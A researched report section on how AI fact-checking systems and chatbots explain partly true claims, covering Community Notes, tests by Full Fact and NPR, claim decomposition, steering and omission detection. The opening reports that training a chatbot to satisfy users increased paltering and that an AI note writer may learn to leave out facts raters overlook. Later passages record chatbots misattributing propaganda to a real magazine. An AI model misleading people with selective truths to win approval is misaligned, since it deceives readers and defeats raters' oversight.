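The Community Writer might make unnoticed omissions more common. One of its models was further trained to write notes that people will find helpful. Another rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and a third deletes notes that start to collect poor ratings. The system can learn to avoid omissions that raters complain about, but omissions they overlook don't lower a note's ratings. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, training a chatbot to satisfy its users increased paltering (misleading people with true statements). The effect may be smaller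 here because notes need approval from people who usually disagree, which is harder to win than one user's satisfaction. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and coverage, so their results don't show whether unnoticed omissions became more common.

X's display rule creates another difficulty with partly true claims. X shows a note only if its writer marked the post as potentially misleading, so notes that confirm a post never appear. *Fact-check?* examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37% objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail without disputing the central claim. Some of these notes probably caught misleading posts, but others may have made a mostly accurate post look false because of a small error.

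### Two tests with different results

Two tests of chatbots published in August 2026 give very different impressions. From February, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images just before publishing its own fact-checks of them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models mistook an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin for a real photograph. Some later corrected themselves and cited Full Fact's article, but chatbots also gave misinformation about some claims that Full Fact had already written about.

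The American broadcaster NPR ran the other test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. Researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with internet access answered all 30 questions, and on average they debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

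The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked the false stories most of the time, Microsoft Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also found that AI summaries left false stories completely unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did, while chatbots did so less often.

The two tests' results are easier to reconcile than they look because Full Fact counted errors, finding 39, while NPR reported a success rate of three-quarters. NPR put 30 questions to each of six chatbots, so about 45 of the 180 answers failed.

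Full Fact's questions were probably harder partly because it asked them before its fact-checks were available, while NewsGuard had already written a report on every story in the NPR test. Morgan Wack, a co-author of *Fact-check?*, told NPR that his research had found more errors where unreliable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Full Fact also asked about images. If nobody has written about an image yet, a chatbot may have to judge it from the picture itself.

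Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. All the stories were false, so a chatbot that disputed everything would have scored perfectly. The lack of true stories is a serious gap, because ChatGPT 3.5 did far worse on true headlines than on false ones in the study by DeVerna and colleagues. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it rated the post true about half the time, so chatbots in public use must confirm claims as well as reject them.

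Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. In another NewsGuard test, Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*). This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer, which NewsGuard counted as a failure. A refusal leaves readers uninformed but doesn't give them a false explanation.

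### Answers that mix true and false statements

One answer in the NPR test gave an accurate warning but failed to correct a false story. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI replied that the claim came from a 2025 report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding.

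A warning that Meta AI had found no official confirmation of the illegal stays "yet" appeared in the answer's sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and again at the end. The warning was true, but the false statement about the source came first and made the story look like genuine journalism. Even the word "yet" suggests a real report awaiting official confirmation. A reader who stopped after a few paragraphs would have seen no warning. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse an answer that first repeats disinformation several times.

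Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes a simpler mistake from March 2026. A post on X captioned video of a large fire near Glasgow Central Station as being from Tel Aviv. Grok replied that the video showed firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building. It was right about the firefighters and the blaze, which anyone watching could confirm, but wrong about the location, which was the point of the question. Grok also insisted that a real photo of the fire was AI-generated.

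### Which evaluations separate misleading answers from false ones?

NPR's reviewers asked whether each answer began by correctly challenging the story, whether it accurately analysed the story or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none was a complete fail, and any other was "muddled". Meta AI's answer seems to belong in the muddled group, because it gave a useful warning but opened badly, but the group also includes answers that contradict themselves. NPR checked the gist and central facts of each answer, not every sentence, so a debunk could still contain smaller errors.

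The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's study are more specific, since raters could tick "incorrect" and "missing key points" separately. But these reasons cover only what raters noticed, and a note can omit a point without misleading anyone. *Fact-check?* recorded only Grok's verdict, the type of dispute and whether the answer named sources, so its data would not show whether Grok's reasons were misleading.

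A 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC scored AI assistants' answers separately for accuracy, sourcing and context. According to the German broadcaster DW, almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem, but only 20% contained major factual errors. Roughly a quarter therefore had a significant problem without a major factual error. These would include answers that misled by leaving out context, had poor sources or presented opinion as fact.

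Sourcing problems are common in search summaries too. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A small fraction of those claims were fabricated.

Full Fact's newer benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, comes closest to recording misleading omissions. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. They scored factual accuracy separately from transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions, but several left out necessary caveats and presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland could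 get an accurate account of England's rules and follow them by mistake.

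## What makes an explanation of a partly true claim less misleading?

Professional fact-checkers have had to solve this problem with little help from research. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents, with 2 to 12 years' experience, about how they explain their verdicts and what they would need from an automated system. Researchers have also tested several technical remedies, though mostly on verdicts or summaries and not on readers.

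### What fact-checkers ask for

The fact-checkers saw advantages in both labels and written verdicts. Readers understand a label at once, but one Polish fact-checker said that labels "make reality much simpler than it is". He would rather readers remembered a short sentence, such as one saying that a claim goes against the most recent reports. He also warned that a loaded verb can slant a sentence. Language models may be especially prone to this, since wording shifted more than anything else in the JANUS summaries.

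Partly true claims were harder to explain than completely false ones and needed more context and space. One fact-checker described explaining a misleading claim as saying "this doesn't prove what you think" and then adding the missing parts. According to the definitions in *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), a paper on an automated fact-checking system, PolitiFact rates a claim Mostly False when it has some truth but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression". An explanation that leaves out those facts doesn't give the reason for the rating.

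Another Polish fact-checker described a simple test for the summary at the top of an article. His team lists its arguments as bullet points, with the verdict last. If the arguments don't fully justify the verdict, the team revises the article. This test would catch the invented explanation about free buses, provided the verdict was right, because "the buses are free", "traffic fell by 30%" and "the post has the wrong month" don't justify Mostly False. But if the writer had wrongly chosen Mostly True, the same three points would seem to justify it, and the test would miss the error.

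All ten wanted readers to be able to repeat a fact-check using its links and data. They wanted an automated system to show which sources it had searched, why it had chosen some of them, and which passage supported the verdict. They preferred original sources, such as official statistics, to news reports about them.

They also wanted reasons for uncertainty. One said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a rating of "only 70% sure" if it came with a reason, such as a key report being by a scientist with several retracted papers. A stated reason would also help readers tell whether a claim is partly true or couldn't be checked, a distinction Grok's mixed verdicts often leave unclear.

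These wishes come from ten fact-checkers, and Warren and colleagues did not test whether explanations that meet them mislead fewer readers. Fact-checkers also have more time and skill than most readers, so the researchers' advice not to sacrifice detail for brevity suits them better than someone reading a reply on a phone.

### Splitting a claim and putting it back together

Many automated systems split a claim into parts and check each one, much as a segmented explanation does. *CREDENCE* (2026) tested this with a small model that judges whether evidence supports a statement. Splitting raised accuracy on all five sets of claims, by 0.2 percentage points for claims that were already simple and by 25.8 points for complex scientific claims. Before splitting, strong evidence for the uncontroversial parts of one scientific claim had obscured the evidence on the part that decided the verdict.

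The system then has to reach a verdict on the whole claim, and *CREDENCE* does this by taking the most common verdict on the parts. That is a poor method for partly true claims. The post about free buses can be split in at least three reasonable ways:

| Parts of the claim | True | False | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses became free in March; traffic fell by 30%; the buses caused the fall | 1 | 2 | False |
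| Buses became free; this was in March; traffic fell by 30%; the buses caused the fall | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Buses became free; this was in March; traffic fell; the fall was 30%; the buses caused the fall | 3 | 2 | True |

The facts are the same in every row, but the verdict changes because a vote gives the month as much weight as the cause. An explanation built from parts therefore still needs a separate conclusion on the whole claim, based on how much each part matters.

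Real rumours have the same problem. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. About 20% of the rumours but only 8% of the parts were false. Even if every false part came from a false rumour, and false rumours had the average number of parts, only about 40% of their parts would be false. Many of the other parts were unverified because the annotators could use only news articles published within about two days of the event.

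Splitting also helped less reliably in this study. It significantly improved a model's verdicts only when each part came with its own evidence passages, selected by people. When the model received the full set of articles again after each part, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Errors on the parts also carried over to the whole claim, but declining to judge a part did less damage than confidently misjudging it. These results suggest that a written explanation should give each part its own source and include a heading for what remains unknown, although Akhter and colleagues measured verdicts and did not test what readers understood.

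Checking every part of a claim correctly can still miss what the whole claim implies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking methods based on formal logic, warns that splitting a claim may preserve its truth but not what readers infer from it. Suppose the post had said only that traffic fell after the town made its buses free in April. Both parts would be true, but the check would miss the suggestion that free buses caused the drop unless the writer listed it as a separate part.

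Formal methods do better when a claim depends on arithmetic. *SoK* reports that VeriFin, which checks financial claims against companies' filed data, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the other systems compared accepted between 6 and 92.

### Controlling the explanation through the verdict

Truong and Tian kept explanations in line with the verdict by putting the verdict in the prompt. REFLEX, the method that Kong and colleagues developed, changes the model's internal activity instead:

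1. The researchers train a small model on claims, verdicts and explanations written by people.
2. They compare its verdicts with those of the original model, and collect the claims that training corrected and the claims that training spoiled.
3. For each group, they find the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A direction here is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the activity.
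4. As the trained model writes, they push its activity towards the first direction or away from the second, using whichever most increases the probability of the right verdict in tests.
5. They cut stretches of text where the activity points the opposite way, because these are often repetitive.

The idea is that the corrected claims capture a better style of reasoning, while the spoiled claims capture facts that training distorted.

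On 200 claims from Snopes, the method raised the verdict score of LLaMA-2, a 2023 model, from 60.6 to 65.0 out of 100. Each score has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With Qwen-3, a newer model, the gains on three datasets were about one point or less.

The method had mixed effects on how misleading the explanations were. Kong and colleagues tried four versions of it with LLaMA-2 on the Snopes claims. All four improved the verdicts, but only one lowered the misleadingness score, from 1.90 to 1.79 on the five-point scale. The version with the best verdicts raised the score to 2.00. Results were more consistent on PolitiFact claims, where the score fell from 1.90 to between 1.77 and 1.80.

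The student raters saw a bigger improvement, from 2.35 to 1.75. But the explanations were also about two-thirds shorter, and the students' readability rating rose from 2.6 to 4.0, so some of the improvement may come from cutting repetition.

An explanation can also be judged less misleading just because it is vaguer. One claim was that 24 of every 100 children in American schools speak Spanish. The evidence covered only English learners and young Hispanics, so the right verdict was "not enough evidence". Before the adjustment, the model rejected the claim on the grounds that the figure was below 24. Afterwards, it still rejected the claim but wrote only that the statistic was wrong. An LLM judge considered this less misleading because it was less specific.

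REFLEX also has a more basic limit for partly true claims. It can make an explanation argue for the right verdict, but it can't supply a fact the model never had, such as the closed bridge. In its main tests, the model worked from memory, without evidence.

### Correcting the claim itself

An older approach was to turn a half-true claim into an accurate one. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that blanks out the part of a claim that fits the evidence worst. A language model then fills the gap using one or two sentences from PolitiFact's explanation.

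One claim was that renovating the Dolphins' stadium would create more than 4,000 new local jobs. According to PolitiFact, the claim left out that these jobs were tied to a 25-month building project and included temporary positions. The program's version was "The Dolphins stadium renovation will create temporary jobs." This adds the most important missing fact, but it drops the number of jobs and suggests that all of them are temporary.

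The researchers used a classifier that rated 85% of 7,433 false and half-true claims as true after editing. This figure is probably too high, because the same classifier had helped to choose the best of five edits for each claim. Two people who checked 100 of the edits gave them an average of 2.3 out of 3 for correctness, where 2 meant that the program had changed the right part of the claim, but incorrectly.

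Current models can write much better sentences than this program could, but the idea is still useful for writing verdicts because it gives readers the missing context in the same sentence as the accurate part. If the figure of 4,000 is right, a fact-check could begin, "The renovation will create more than 4,000 local jobs, but they depend on a 25-month building project and some are temporary."

### Looking for what is missing

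Most automatic checks start from what a model wrote, so they have nothing to examine when the text omits a fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) changes one fact in the source, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures whether the summary becomes less probable as a summary of the changed source.

In the bus example, the source might state that repairs had closed the main bridge. The method would change "the main bridge" to "the town library" and ask a language model how probable each explanation is before and after:

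Dependence = average log-probability with the original source − average log-probability with the changed source

A log-probability is negative and gets closer to zero as the text becomes more probable. Suppose replacing the fact about the bridge lowers the log-probability of an explanation that mentions it from −1.20 to −1.35, so the explanation's dependence on that fact is 0.15. An explanation that never mentions the bridge might go from −1.30 to −1.31, a dependence of 0.01, which suggests that it left the fact out. Averaging over several replacements makes the result more stable.

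Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it. Given a random summary of each kind, the method would pick out the one with the omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%, and the best method that did not alter the source reached 64%.

There are good reasons not to rely on it for fact-checks yet. It partly detected changes in wording, and its success rate fell to between 59% and 62% after the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the source without changing its meaning. A simpler version, with one replacement per fact, did better with quantities (89%) than with qualifications (77%) or the reasons for a decision (72%), but a partly true claim often depends on a qualification or a reason. In the published examples, the "omission" is a vaguer phrase,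 such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters", which is a milder fault than leaving out the bridge altogether.

The method also needs someone to choose the fact to test. It could confirm that an explanation leaves out the bridge closure, but not that the closure matters more than the colour of the buses. If the search never found the closure, the source would contain nothing about it to change.

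### Letting readers check

Another remedy is to leave the explanation as it is and give readers a way to verify it. In the experiment where a chatbot gave people false health information, Liao and Sundar compared four designs: no verification, an icon warning of possible errors, a verification button people had to press before continuing, and an optional one. McVerry reports that nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button.

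People who press an optional button may already be more doubtful, so the button may not be the only cause of the result. The experiment also doesn't show whether verification would reduce trust in accurate answers.

This kind of tool could backfire when a misleading explanation is made of true statements. If it checked the bus explanation sentence by sentence, it would confirm every sentence and make the reader more confident in the wrong conclusion. A button that searched for evidence against the claim's main point would be more useful. Links have the same weakness as sentence-by-sentence checks, even if they pass a test such as citation masking and recovery.

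### A segmented explanation, rewritten

The original explanation of the post about free buses had 30 words:

> It is true that the town's buses are free and that the centre had 30% fewer cars in September than in March. It is false that the buses became free in March. They became free in April.

A less misleading version might be:

> The post is mostly false because the free buses did not cause the fall in traffic. The centre did have 30% fewer cars in September than in March, but that was because repairs had closed the main bridge into the centre all summer. When the bridge reopened in October, traffic went straight back to its March level, although the buses were still free. The post also makes a minor error about the date, as the buses became free in April, not in March.

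Each change should prevent a particular mistake:

| Change | Mistake it should prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a conclusion on the main point | Assuming that the free buses cut traffic because nothing denies it | Indirect, from experiments |
| Restores the closed bridge | Having no other explanation for the drop | Indirect, from experiments |
| Mentions the bridge again beside the 30% figure | Taking a true figure as support for the post | Reasoning only |
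| Uses headings that show how much each error matters | Giving the month as much weight as the cause | Reasoning only |

There is a modest reason to open an explanation with the verdict rather than with background. The support comes partly from the half-truth effect, in which a true first statement makes a post seem more truthful, although headings may weaken the effect. The truth sandwich also put accurate information first, but it made the verdict less explicit and did not reduce belief.

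The evidence for restoring the missing explanation is somewhat better. In the Dutch experiment on a diet claim, the most effective fact-check gave the fullest explanation of when the claim held. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot was much less effective at arguing against conspiracy theories when it didn't use evidence or reasoned argument. Neither experiment used a claim like this one, which combines a real figure with a false cause.

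The last two changes follow from Grice's account of what readers infer. They are easy to defend, but nobody seems to have tested either them or the rewritten version as a whole.

A published version would also link the traffic figures to the counts and the bridge closure to an official notice. Fact-checkers ask for such links, which would let a doubtful reader confirm the decisive fact, but the verification experiment suggests they will mainly help readers who follow them.

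### What the changes cost

The new version has 85 words, nearly three times as many as the old one. Some readers will stop after the first sentence, so it has to be right on its own. Extra length doesn't necessarily make a correction more persuasive, since replies about half as long worked at least as well as the standard ones in the same conspiracy experiment. A sensible compromise is a short explanation with the decisive fact, followed by the sources and search steps for readers who want to repeat the check.

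A firm opening can also lose nuance. Someone who reads only that the post is "mostly false" may conclude that traffic never fell. The first sentence could instead be "Traffic fell because a bridge was closed, not because the buses were free." This keeps the accurate part and gives the real cause, but it begins with what the post got right. No experiment shows which opening would leave fewer readers with a false belief.

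Ranking the errors requires judging what the main point is, and readers may differ. For most people, the post is about whether free buses cut traffic, but someone who wants a refund on a bus ticket from March will care most about the month. The headings therefore need to make clear that "minor" means minor for the claim about traffic.

The problem is most serious when the evidence is mixed. Suppose traffic had settled at 15% below its March level after the bridge reopened. The closure would then explain about half of the drop. The free buses might explain the rest, but so might higher petrol prices or a new car park outside the centre. "The free buses did not cause the fall in traffic" would be too strong. A better opening would be "A closed bridge explains about half of the fall in traffic. It is unclear whether the free buses explain the rest."

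Some of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed publish inconclusive verdicts and set out all the evidence for readers. One argued that "the lack of information is also information", because it can show that little evidence supports a popular belief. But leaving readers to weigh everything themselves is risky. Showing readers arguments for both sides protected them when a model's verdict was wrong, but made them less accurate when it was right.

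A model that must always open with a conclusion will probably give a firm one even when the evidence doesn't justify it. Its instructions should therefore let it answer "unclear" and require it to name the evidence that would settle the question. In the altered bus example, that could be traffic counts from similar towns that kept their fares. Telling the model to be accurate also helps, and sharply reduced false statements in the conspiracy experiments. But an accurate model can still leave out important facts, such as the bridge.
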